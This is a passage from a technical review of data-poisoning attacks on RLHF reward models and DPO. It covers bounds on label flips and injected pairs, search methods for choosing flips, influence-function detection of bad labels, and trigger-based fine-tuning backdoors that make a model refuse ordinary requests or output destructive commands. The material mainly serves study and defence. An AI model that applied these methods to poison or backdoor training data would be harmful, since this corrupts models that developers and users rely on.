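The other condition uses coherence, written μ, which measures how parallel the shifts are. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, so it is 0 if they are all at right angles and 1 if any two lie along the same line. The squared length of a sum of K vectors contains K squared lengths and K(K − 1) products between different vectors, and each product is at most μB². No attack with K flips can succeed if

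(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1))

If ten flips each cause a shift of length 1, the total shift is at most 3.2 at a coherence of 0, 5.8 at 0.263 and 9.1 at 0.807. The last two coherence values are from real preference data. The attacker's gain can grow in proportion to the number of flips when the shifts are nearly parallel, but only with the square root of that number when they are at right angles.

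Coherence is a crude summary, though. Two near-duplicates are enough to bring it close to 1 for a whole dataset, and the condition then reduces to the simple bound based on length. Coherence also uses absolute values, so it is high for two opposite shifts even though they would cancel.

A sharper test takes each shift's component along the required direction and adds up the K largest. If the total is less than ‖g†‖ − ε, no K flips can succeed. In the small example, the components are 0, 1 and 1, so an exact match would need at least two flips, and (10, 0) contributes nothing. This test still ignores the components perpendicular to the required direction.

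All of these tests can prove that an attack is impossible, but an attack they fail to rule out may still be impossible. They also require the defender to specify the attacker's target, because g† is the gradient at that target. They are therefore more useful for checking whether a particular feared outcome is possible than for certifying a dataset as safe.

### Searching for the flips

Yang, Xu and Lai propose two ways to search for a good set. The greedy search repeatedly picks the unused shift closest to the line of the residual, the part still missing, and subtracts it until the residual is small or the budget runs out. It divides out each shift's length when comparing them, so it doesn't favor shifts just for being long.

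A larger budget can make the greedy search do worse. In the small example, the search first takes (0, 1), which leaves a residual of 1, and then takes (1, 1), which leaves the residual unchanged. With a budget of three flips, it would next take (10, 0), because that vector lies along the same line as the missing part, which is now (−1, 0). But a flip can push only one way, and this one pushes the wrong way, so the residual jumps to 11.

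The whole-number combinations of the shifts form a regular grid of points, and the lattice search looks for the point nearest the target. Each label can be flipped only once, so the method penalizes using a shift more than once. If the penalty is too strong, the search tends to flip too few labels. The search considers flips in combination rather than one at a time, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of pairs. On a shared test with 50 pairs, it took 0.69 seconds, about 5,000 times as long as the greedy search.

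Low coherence limits what any K flips can achieve, but it helps the greedy search, which can easily pick the wrong shift when many are nearly parallel. On 200 artificial vectors with a coherence of 0.197, the search is guaranteed in theory to recover hidden sets of up to three flips. It still found most of the flips in somewhat larger sets, with accuracy falling gradually as the sets grew.

Confusing two preference pairs whose shifts are nearly parallel and similar in length makes little difference to an attacker, because either pair pushes the reward model in nearly the same way. A defender who removes one of these pairs may leave several others in the data with nearly the same effect.

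### Tests on Stanford Human Preferences

The experiments on real data used 20,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. Yang, Xu and Lai used a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each prompt and response into a vector of 768 numbers. They trained a log-linear DPO policy on these vectors with β = 1 and computed the shift each flip would cause. The longest shift in the subset for the lattice search was 3.47, more than the limit of 2 they assume in their theory, so the minimum number of flips for this data is (‖g†‖ − ε)/3.47.

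In the main comparison, they took 50 pairs, chose 7 at random, and defined the target as the result of flipping those 7. Both searches recovered exactly the chosen flips. The policy trained on the flipped labels ended up at a distance of 0.224 from the policy trained on the clean labels. In the runs that measured closeness to the target, the distance was about 0.012. (Both figures add up absolute differences in probability.)

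The experiments were set up so that a successful attack existed. They show that the searches can find a hidden solution and that flipping 14% of a small dataset changes the policy, but not how often a solution exists for a goal that an attacker would choose. With 50 pairs and 768 dimensions, an arbitrary target would almost never have an exact solution, because sums of 50 vectors span at most 50 dimensions. A dataset with tens of thousands of pairs offers far more combinations, so close approximations are probably much easier to find, but the experiments didn't test this.

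The distance of 0.012 is also hard to interpret. When the researchers raised the lattice search's penalty until it no longer recovered the chosen flips, the trained policy's distance from the target changed only slightly. They suggest that, with so little training data, different sets of flips can produce similar policies. If so, a policy close to the target is weak evidence that the search found the right flips. The distance of 0.224 from the clean policy is better evidence that the flips mattered.

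A larger test used 401 pairs and 10 hidden flips. Coherence was 0.807 in a random subset and 0.263 in a subset selected for low coherence. The theoretical guarantee for the greedy search covered only one flip in the random subset and two in the low-coherence subset. The search recovered more of the hidden flips in the low-coherence subset, often leaving almost no residual after about ten picks. In the random subset it made more wrong choices, and later picks sometimes increased the residual, as in the small example.

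All of this assumes the attacker knows the feature vectors, the data and the target weights. A crowdworker who contributes a few hundred labels would know none of them exactly.

### How many injected pairs an attack needs

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many pairs an attacker must add, rather than flip, to make training produce a chosen target policy, either through a reward model and reinforcement learning or through DPO. They assume the attacker can write a pair of responses with any desired vector difference. This assumption favors the attacker, since a suitable text may not exist.

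Their counts depend on the fact that an injected pair loses its pull. Let ω† be the reward weights that the attacker wants and z an injected pair's vector difference. At those weights the pair has a reward gap of x = ω†·z, and its pull along ω† is proportional to

x / (1 + eˣ)

A longer difference increases x but reduces the prediction error, and beyond x = 1.28 the error falls proportionally faster than x grows. Their product therefore never exceeds 0.278, whereas flip shifts have no upper limit. When the product peaks, the target model already gives the attacker's label a probability of 78%. More extreme pairs add less, so the attacker has to use more pairs.

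The table gives the main counts for single responses to prompts. It leaves out rounding and the attacker's tolerance for a near miss. Here n is the number of clean pairs, λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights, and θ† and θ_ref are the weights of the target and reference policies.

| Clean pairs | Reward model, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | λ‖ω†‖²/0.278 are enough | λ‖θ† − θ_ref‖²/0.278 are enough, and at least about that many are necessary |
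| n | (λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖)/0.278 are enough | At least λ‖θ† − θ_ref‖²/0.278 − n are necessary |

With λ = 0.1, reward weights of length 10 and no clean data, 36 identical pairs are enough. With 1,000 clean pairs, the number guaranteed to be enough rises to about 72,000. But the formula uses the worst case for how strongly the clean data counteracts the attack, so its estimate can be far too high. In the earlier example with 1,000 identical pairs, it gives about 7,200, although 2,718 are enough.

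In the published statement, the injected pairs point along ω†, but in the proof they point along the clean data's gradient at ω†. Only pairs along the gradient can cancel it. The two directions agree when there is no clean data, and otherwise only by coincidence.

For DPO, the number of poisoned pairs that is sufficient also grows with the number of clean pairs, n, but the minimum number needed falls as n grows. Nika and colleagues derive this minimum by assuming the best case for the attacker, in which the clean pairs are ones the attacker would have added anyway. With λ = 0.1, policy weights 10 apart and 1,000 clean pairs, the minimum is 36 − 1,000 = −964, which rules nothing out. They acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the clean dataset is small or the target is far from the reference policy.

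*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this work as showing that an attacker must add a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the dataset. The bounds don't establish that, because the proportional growth is in the counts that are enough and not in the minimum. For some goals it is true all the same. If each injected pair supplies at most 0.278, and the loss is convex, then an attacker who wants a linear reward model to end at ω† needs at least

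n · (L − 0.693) / 0.278

injected pairs, where L is the average loss on the clean pairs at ω† and 0.693 is the loss from guessing. An attacker who wants a model that gets the clean data badly wrong, with an average loss of 1, must add at least 1.1 pairs for every clean one. If the attacker wants to change only one narrow behaviour, the target model can still fit most of the clean data well. L is then below 0.693 and the minimum disappears. Under this bound, a large clean dataset protects against wholesale corruption but not against a narrow change that few clean pairs contradict.

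Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. Much of this difference may come from the penalty on the weights. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, their weights are related by ω = β(θ − θ_ref), and the two methods have the same loss on every preference pair. The only difference is that the reward model's penalty uses the squared length of ω, while DPO's uses the squared length of θ − θ_ref, which is 1/β² times as large. At β = 0.1 and the same λ, DPO's penalty is 100 times as strong, and with no clean data an attacker needs about 100 times as many injected pairs, however far the target is from the reference policy. A developer could make the reward model equally resistant by raising λ a hundredfold, but it would then also learn less from honest pairs.

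## Influence functions, and how far they can be trusted

An influence function estimates how different a finished reward model would be if it had been trained without a given preference pair. Defenders usually want to know this, whereas the pair's gradient only shows how far the pair moves the model in one step. The estimate uses the trained model's gradients and curvature, without retraining. It works well for one pair and a linear score head, but it is less reliable in deep networks, and the sum of the estimates for many pairs can be badly wrong.

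### The estimate for a linear score head

Suppose training has found the weights ŵ that minimize the total loss on the clean pairs, including a small penalty on the squared length of the weights. The total gradient at ŵ is zero. Now add a pair whose loss has gradient g at ŵ. The total gradient there becomes g, so the minimum must be somewhere else. If the weights move by a small step δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the total loss's second derivatives. The new minimum is where the two cancel:

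g + Hδ = 0, so δ = −H⁻¹g

Let t = h_A − h_B be the vector difference for the comparison the attacker cares about. The score gap between A and B changes by t·δ. The added pair's gradient is −(1 − σ(d))·Δ, so

change in target gap ≈ −t·H⁻¹g = (1 − σ(d)) · t·H⁻¹Δ

This contains the prediction error, and Δ gives both the distance and the direction. The only new term is H⁻¹, and the formula would give the effect of a single gradient step if the learning rate replaced it.

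Flipping a label changes the gradient by Δ, measured under the original label, so the target gap changes by about −t·H⁻¹Δ. The prediction error cancels, as it did for the flip shift. An attack by Wu and colleagues also uses gradients to choose which labels to flip.

The method comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made it practical for larger models by computing products with H⁻¹ without building the matrix. They tested it on logistic regression, which has the same form as a score head on a frozen backbone. They trained a model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 images estimated to have the most influence on one misclassified test image, removing one at a time. The predicted changes in the loss on that test image closely matched the actual changes.

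### What the clean data already covers

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the Hessian is a sum with one term for each clean pair, plus the penalty:

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · ΔΔᵀ

where p is σ(d) for that pair. Each pair adds curvature along its own vector difference and none at right angles to it. The Hessian therefore works as a record of how much clean data covers each direction. Moving the weights in a well-covered direction raises the loss on many pairs, which push back. Koh and Liang call this "resistance".

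In the next example, all vector differences have length 1. A common direction has 10,000 clean pairs and might separate answers that address the question from those that don't. A rare direction, at right angles to it, has 100 clean pairs and might separate answers that recommend one company from those that recommend its rival. In each group, 80% of the labels favour one kind of response, so the model learns p = 0.8 for the majority's choice, a reward gap of 1.39. Each pair adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the curvature. The penalty is small enough to ignore. The attacker adds one pair with the minority's label.

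| | Common direction | Rare direction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 10,000 | 100 |
| Curvature from clean pairs | 1,600 | 16 |
| Length of the poisoned pair's gradient | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Estimated change in the gap | −0.0005 | −0.05 |
| Actual change after retraining | −0.0005 | −0.049 |

The two poisoned pairs have the same prediction error, distance and gradient length, so a ranking by gradient length would rank them equally, but one has a hundred times the effect of the other.

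These figures assume that training continues until the loss stops falling. Suppose instead that it starts from the fitted weights and makes one pass in random order, one pair at a time, at a learning rate of 0.01. The poisoned pair first moves the gap by 0.008 in both the common and the rare direction. Later clean pairs then undo, on average, about 94% of that in the common direction and 8% in the rare one, so the lasting effect is about fifteen times larger in the rare direction. Coverage still matters a lot in a short run, but less than the formula implies.

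Koh and Liang show how much influence a few examples can have when no others constrain the model in the same direction. They trained logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after deliberately removing most of the children from the data. Of the four children left, three had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those errors, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

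Koh and Liang also used influence functions to attack an image classifier in which only the last layer was trained. It had 1,800 training images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They attacked each of those 591 separately. Invisibly small changes to a single training image were enough to reverse the prediction for 57% of them, and changes to ten training images reversed all but one. The attack moved the training images in directions in which the training data varied little. An attacker who poisons preference pairs has less freedom, because they can't change text by tiny amounts in any direction they like.

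### Hat values and pairs with no company

Pregibon (1981) warned in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* that a logistic fit is extremely sensitive to outlying responses and to extreme points in the input space. In a reward model, an outlying response is a label with a large prediction error, and an extreme point is a pair whose vector difference is unusually long or points in a direction that few other pairs cover.

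The hat value measures how extreme a point is. For a preference pair in the training data, it is

h = p(1 − p) · ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ

A pair's hat value ranges from 0 to 1, and is close to 1 when the fit in a direction depends almost entirely on that pair. In the example above, the clean pairs have hat values of 0.01 in the rare direction and 0.0001 in the common one. Rodríguez explains in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* that hat values show potential influence, and that measuring actual influence also requires the residual (how far the outcome is from the prediction). Cook's distance, a standard statistic, combines the hat value and the residual.

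In logistic regression, unlike ordinary linear regression, a pair's hat value also depends on how confidently the model ranks the pair, through the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 but only 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so with the same Δ and H, a pair with a gap of 6 has a hat value about 100 times smaller than a pair with a gap of 0. A low hat value can therefore mean either that other data covers the direction of Δ or that the model is confident. A defender who wants to measure coverage alone can drop the factor and use ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ.

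The hat value also shows when the influence estimate is likely to fail. For example, an injected pair might have a vector difference of length 1 in a direction that no clean pair covers, so that only a penalty of λ = 0.1 opposes it. Retraining with that pair would raise its own gap from 0 to 1.63.

| | Influence estimate | Estimate with one-step correction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the pair to a clean model | +5.0 | +1.43 | +1.63 |
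| Removing it from the poisoned model | −0.69 | −1.63 | −1.63 |

The plain estimate is three times too large for adding the pair and less than half the true size for removing it, because the pair supplies much of the curvature in its own direction and the plain estimate ignores how the curvature changes when the pair is added or removed. Pregibon's one-step approximation corrects for this. For a removal, it divides the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the pair's leverage, here 0.58.

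Defenders normally look for poison after training, so an uncorrected search underrates poisoned pairs that are unlike any in the clean data, and those may be the ones with the most leverage. Statisticians have designed bounded-influence estimators, which limit how far any one observation can move the fit.

### Finding bad labels in preference data

The formula estimates how each training pair affects a chosen target. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons as the target, and flagged the training pairs that raised this loss the most.

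They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user. All the flips in each experiment served one goal, as an attacker's would. The trusted set for the first experiment had 2,629 pairs in which the better response was also concise. The set for the second had 171 pairs in which the better response was not sycophantic.

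The influence scores had an AUC of 0.80 for the length flips and 0.71 for the sycophancy flips. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Other scores, based on the reward model's uncertainty or on distance from the trusted pairs, reached about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence scores detected 5 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o did, and 15 points more of the sycophancy flips.

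As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough for accurate detection, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the trusted pairs from a different dataset, AUC fell to 0.62. Sets chosen to expose a particular bias also worked better than a general validation set, so a defender has to suspect a particular kind of manipulation before the method can find it. If no trusted comparison involves the attacker's goal, a pair that serves that goal may look harmless.

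Min and colleagues then searched the original dataset without flipping any labels themselves. Human reviewers judged that 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The reviewers agreed with the original label in 38 of the suspicious pairs and called the other 15 ties. Influence is therefore a good way to decide which pairs to review first, but automatically deleting the suspicious pairs would also remove many correct labels.

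A defender without a target can measure how much each pair affects its own loss. For a score head, this self-influence is the squared prediction error times ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, so it is high for pairs that the model both predicts badly and has seen few similar examples of. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails after flipping a random 10% of the spam labels. A reviewer who checked emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than one who checked those with the highest loss first.

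Deleting flagged pairs has improved accuracy less. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between short summaries. They left out the texts being summarized to save computation. They estimated each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained. Removing 10% worked best, raising test accuracy by 1.5%, but with only 1,000 test pairs, that gain over using all the data was not statistically significant.

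Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tested gradient similarity, a simpler score that leaves out the Hessian. It seemed no better than random choice at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced the reward model to guessing, while removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful left accuracy at about 56%. They suggest that curvature matters more around harmful pairs. That is possible, but the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were the worst, so it is hard to see why only one of them could find harmful pairs. Some of the difference may be noise, since the tests used one small dataset.

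### How few votes decide a leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena fit a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between pairs of chatbots. Each chatbot has a single score, so a vote's vector difference has a 1 for one chatbot, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The fit is a logistic regression with far fewer parameters than a reward model, so it is easy to check influence estimates against a full refit.

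In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how each vote affected the gap between two chatbots' scores, removed the votes with the largest estimated effects and refitted the scores. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader. When they instead removed a random 1%, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

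In both deciding votes, a top-ranked version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker chatbot. The fitted model gives such a result a low probability, so the prediction error is large. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, disagreed with the human vote in both cases.

The result reflects both large errors and the nearly equal scores of the two leading chatbots. After the researchers removed every vote involving the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 more removals. It took 63 when they first removed every vote involving the second- to fifth-placed chatbots. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, changing the leader meant removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The study is better evidence that close rankings are fragile than that individual votes have enormous leverage. A reward model has the same weakness wherever it scores two responses almost equally.

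Flipping the two deciding votes would have done little more than removing them, because their prediction errors were so large.

Huang and colleagues refitted the scores each time, so the changes they report are certain. Their search can still miss vulnerable rankings, because several votes may have a large joint effect even when none looks influential alone. Statisticians call this problem masking.

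### Local estimates in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Deep networks often meet neither condition, since training usually stops before reaching a minimum and the loss may curve downward in some directions. Where it curves downward, the formula can give meaningless results. Researchers deal with this by damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction.

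Koh and Liang tested a damped estimate on a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, which is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. Min and colleagues computed gradients for 42 million parameters, compressed them and used an approximate inverse Hessian. The worst-case error of that approximation grows with the size of the network's layers, and they note that exact influence, which they would need to check it, is infeasible to compute for large language models. They show that the scores find biased labels, which supports the ranking more than the size of any one estimate.

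Damping also makes influence functions understate the effect of poor coverage. Both Koh and Liang's network and the TL;DR study used a damping constant of 0.01. If H is an average over pairs, this adds 101 to the total curvature in the worked example with 10,100 pairs. The curvatures become 1,701 and 117, and the estimated difference in effect falls from a hundredfold to about fifteenfold. The single pass at a learning rate of 0.01 happens to give about the same difference, since stopping early also limits how far the weights move in rare directions. Heavy damping may therefore suit a short run, but in a long one it would make poison in a rare direction look safer than it is.

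The formula can also fail when the loss isn't smooth. Koh and Liang tried it on a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is two straight lines that meet at a corner. The second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner, and the estimates were far too large. When they smoothed the loss, the correlation between estimated and actual changes rose to 0.95. The Bradley-Terry loss is already smooth, so a reward model's score head doesn't have this problem.

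### Effects that do not add up

People usually estimate the effect of a group of pairs by adding up the individual estimates. In the rare direction of the worked example, where 80 clean labels favour one side and 20 the other, the sum soon becomes inaccurate as the group grows.

| Poisoned pairs added | Sum of influence estimates | Actual fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
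| 60 | 3.0 | 1.39 |

Each added pair raises the probability that the model assigns to the next pair's label, so later pairs change the reward gap less. The pairs are redundant, in that their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. When a defender removes pairs, the error has the opposite sign, and the sum is too small. Removing 40 of the 80 majority labels lowers the gap by 0.69, but the estimates add up to 0.5.

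Poisoned pairs are complementary when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the same data, pairs that are redundant in their effect on the gap can be complementary in their effect on whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the attack succeeds only if the gap becomes negative. Adding 30 poisoned pairs fails, and so does adding a different 31. Adding all 61 succeeds, because the minority label then outnumbers the majority label by 81 to 80.

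Pairs can also be complementary because of their directions, as with the two flips described earlier whose sideways parts cancel.

In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a correction for every two examples in the group. They prove for logistic regression that, when the aim is to lower a loss, two similar examples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. In a reward model the label is already part of Δ, so pairs that push in nearly the same direction are redundant and those that push in nearly opposite directions are complementary.

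Their correction depends on the curvature of the target. It tracked actual retraining better than plain sums did in all six of their tests, which ranged from logistic regression to a small image network. But the gap between two fixed responses is linear in the score head's weights, so it has no curvature and the correction would be zero for every row of the table above. The shortfall there comes from the training loss, which becomes more curved as the attacker adds pairs. To predict a reward gap, a defender would have to model that change in curvature or retrain.

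### Choosing whole sets of poisoned examples

The most direct evidence on interaction comes from supervised fine-tuning with triggers. Each poisoned example in *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) pairs a prompt containing a trigger with the response the attacker wants. The paper uses no preference comparisons or reward model, and it does not test poisoning of RLHF.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to do one of three things when the trigger appeared: refuse ordinary requests, output a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. Within each setting, they kept the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which poisoned examples they took from a pool of 800 or 900. Attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

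Their method, SAILS, learns to score whole sets. It fine-tunes the model on a few hundred random sets and measures the results, then trains a small language model to predict from a set's text how well it will work. The small model ranks a very large number of new sets. SAILS fine-tunes on only the most promising ones, adds the results to the small model's training data and repeats. The table gives average success rates over the three settings with poisoned sets of two to five examples.

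| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 1,500 | 24% |
| Best influence-based method | 10 | 40% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 56% |
| Best influence-based method | 1,500 | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 77% |

Muhamed and colleagues report that SAILS beat the strongest influence baselines by an average of 30 percentage points. However, SAILS used 1,500 runs, while those baselines tested only their ten highest-ranked sets. With equal numbers of runs, which is a fairer comparison, the gain was still large at 21 points, and the influence-based ranking did no better on average than trying 1,500 random sets and keeping the best.

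The refusal setting shows why ranking single examples fails. The researchers built a set one example at a time, testing every possible addition by fine-tuning. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that ranked best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the top one, a fully redundant set, reached 0%.

Part of the jump from 0% to 76% may be the threshold effect described above. A model can move steadily toward the attacker's response without producing it, and 82% of random sets in this setting had a success rate of exactly zero. SAILS therefore learns to predict the model's loss on the attacker's response, which changes before the success rate does. Defenders testing their own pipelines could use this loss too, because an attack with a success rate of zero may be only one or two examples short of working.

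More accurate influence estimates would not solve the problem, because adding them up still leaves out interactions between examples. Searching a larger pool for sets with high sums can even make the results worse. In a test on a much smaller model, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 examples raised the predicted effects of the sets chosen by TRAK, a fast relative of influence functions, but lowered their success rate from 36% to 16%. The success rate for SAILS rose from 60% to 68%.

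These percentages should not be applied to reward models. The smaller experiments trained on 100 or 200 clean examples for 50 epochs, whereas reward models usually train on tens of thousands of pairs for one epoch. The attacks also depended on batch size. When the researchers doubled the clean data, the same poisoned sets never succeeded if each step used the whole dataset, but had success rates of up to 71% in some runs with small batches. Adding up influences probably fails for reward models too, because the Bradley-Terry loss is also curved.

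*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from reward models. The researchers selected from 155,577 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena users, aiming to train a reward model that did well on science, mathematics and coding. Choosing the pairs with the best influence scores worked less well than choosing them with TRAK. When the researchers kept only a small share of the data, the chosen pairs were skewed toward longer responses, and the loss rose sharply. They think the reward model had learned length as a shortcut. Redundancy in preference data could do harm in this way, since pairs that each look helpful may all teach the model the same irrelevant trait.

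The paper's own method gives every pair a weight and adjusts all the weights together, based on how each one affects the target loss over long stretches of training. It reached a test loss of 0.578, against 0.619 for TRAK, the best of the selection methods. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions between pairs, because this method also follows the training run more accurately and keeps all the data.

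Driss and colleagues also mixed in pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Training on the mixture without weights could harm the reward model, especially when there were few honest pairs. Weights learned with 3,000 trusted expert comparisons as the target restored its performance in almost all cases. The bots were not trying to defeat this defence, and an attacker whose goal was not covered by those comparisons would be harder to catch.

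## Experiments on choosing which labels to flip

Researchers have tested several rules for choosing which labels an attacker should flip. In the two studies that compared chosen flips with random ones directly, the chosen flips usually did better, and in one study they had the same effect as four to eight times as many random flips. But the best rule varied with the data and the attacker's goal. Nobody reported how far apart the responses in the chosen pairs were, so these experiments test the theory only indirectly.

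### How many random flips a reward model tolerates

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped a random 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models, of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. These percentages understate the damage, because guessing is right half the time. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

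Accuracy holds up because random flips shrink reward gaps without reversing them. Suppose people prefer one kind of response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. After someone flips 30% of the labels at random, 62% of the labels still favour it. The gap falls to 0.49, but the ranking is the same. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as the noise increased.

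In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF and measured their accuracy and reward gaps on 8,552 held-out pairs. Flipping a random 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although it changed which response the model preferred in 11% of held-out pairs. The smaller model's average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%. In the example above, the gap would halve at 22%.

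With half the labels flipped, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than a random one. The selected response's score still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only the scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives results for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. Some of the random labels would have been correct by chance, so probably closer to an eighth of the labels were reversed. Accuracy fell more on Reasoning pairs than on Safety pairs. This fits the distances that Xie and colleagues measured, since the two responses in an honest reasoning pair tend to be close together, which weakens the signal. Safety labels may also be clearer, which is the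 paper's own explanation.

More data can average out random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what noise-free judges would have chosen, yet the reward models followed nearly the same scaling trend as without noise. The researchers drew these labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fell on pairs of nearly equal quality. Human errors also depend on the pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Uniform random flips therefore imitate honest mistakes imperfectly, but they are a fair baseline for an attacker who picks labels to flip at random.

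A reward model that tolerates 30% random flips may still be vulnerable to an attacker who controls 1% of the labels. The tolerance figures measure accuracy over all pairs, but an attacker may want to change the score of a single response, which hardly affects overall accuracy.

### Flipping the pairs closest to a target

In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared two families of selection rules on language, simulated robots, video games and product reviews. Their attacker tries to promote or demote one target outcome. A promotion succeeds to the extent that the target scores at least as high as other outcomes. The researchers made the attacker's task as hard as possible by promoting the outcome that the clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

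The gradient rule treats each label as a number that can change by a fraction and estimates how a small change in it would alter the target's score relative to the average outcome. The estimate contains the inverse Hessian, so it is in effect an influence function for the attacker's goal. An attacker wouldn't know the developer's random initial weights, so Wu and colleagues averaged the estimates over several random initializations. They then flipped the labels with the largest values, up to the budget.

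The closeness rule, which doesn't need the Hessian, promotes a target by flipping the pairs whose rejected response is closest to it, so that near-copies of the target become the chosen responses. To demote a target, it flips the pairs whose chosen response is closest. Wu and colleagues measured closeness in three ways: the distance between the raw inputs, the distance between the clean model's internal vectors, and the difference between the clean model's scores.

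The language experiment used a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs labeled for which response is less harmful. The gradient rule required too much computation for a model of this size, so the experiment tested only the closeness rule, in a single run. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90 pairs, gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion, and test accuracy barely fell.

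Wu and colleagues attribute this result largely to the dataset. It contains comparisons of a limited set of responses to a limited set of prompts, so many responses are identical or nearly so. An attacker can therefore flip many comparisons that involve near-copies of the target response. The 0.3% figure applies to promoting a known response in a repetitive dataset. It would probably take more flips to promote a response that resembles nothing else in the data, or a general habit that appears in many different forms.

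They also tested whether the attack still worked after reinforcement learning, this time with a randomly chosen target response. Without an attack, the trained language model chose that response less than 1% of the time. It chose it 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped. They did not report this test for the 0.3% budget.

The table gives the promotion results for all the domains.

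| Data | Reward model | More effective rule | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labels | LLaMA-7B | Only closeness tested | 100% with 0.3% flipped |
| Three simulated robots | Neural network | Gradient | About 50% to 90% with 10% flipped |
| Three Atari games | Neural network | Little difference | Nearly 50% with 5% flipped |
| Amazon reviews | Neural network | Closeness | 100% with 5% flipped |
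| Amazon reviews | Linear | Gradient, slightly | 100% with 10% flipped |

Neither rule was best in every task. For demotion in the Atari games, the closeness rule nearly always beat the gradient rule. In one of the robot tasks, the closeness rule demoted the target almost completely with only 1% of labels flipped. The best measure of closeness also varied. Distance between the raw inputs worked best in one Atari game and worst in another.

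The gradient rule is designed to predict the effect of each flip, but it relies on approximations, which may explain how a simple ranking could beat it. It treats labels as continuous, although an attacker can only flip them or leave them alone. For images and text, Wu and colleagues also had to compress the inputs to 20 dimensions before they could use the rule effectively. The gradient rule did best where the inputs were small enough to use directly, as in the robot tasks.

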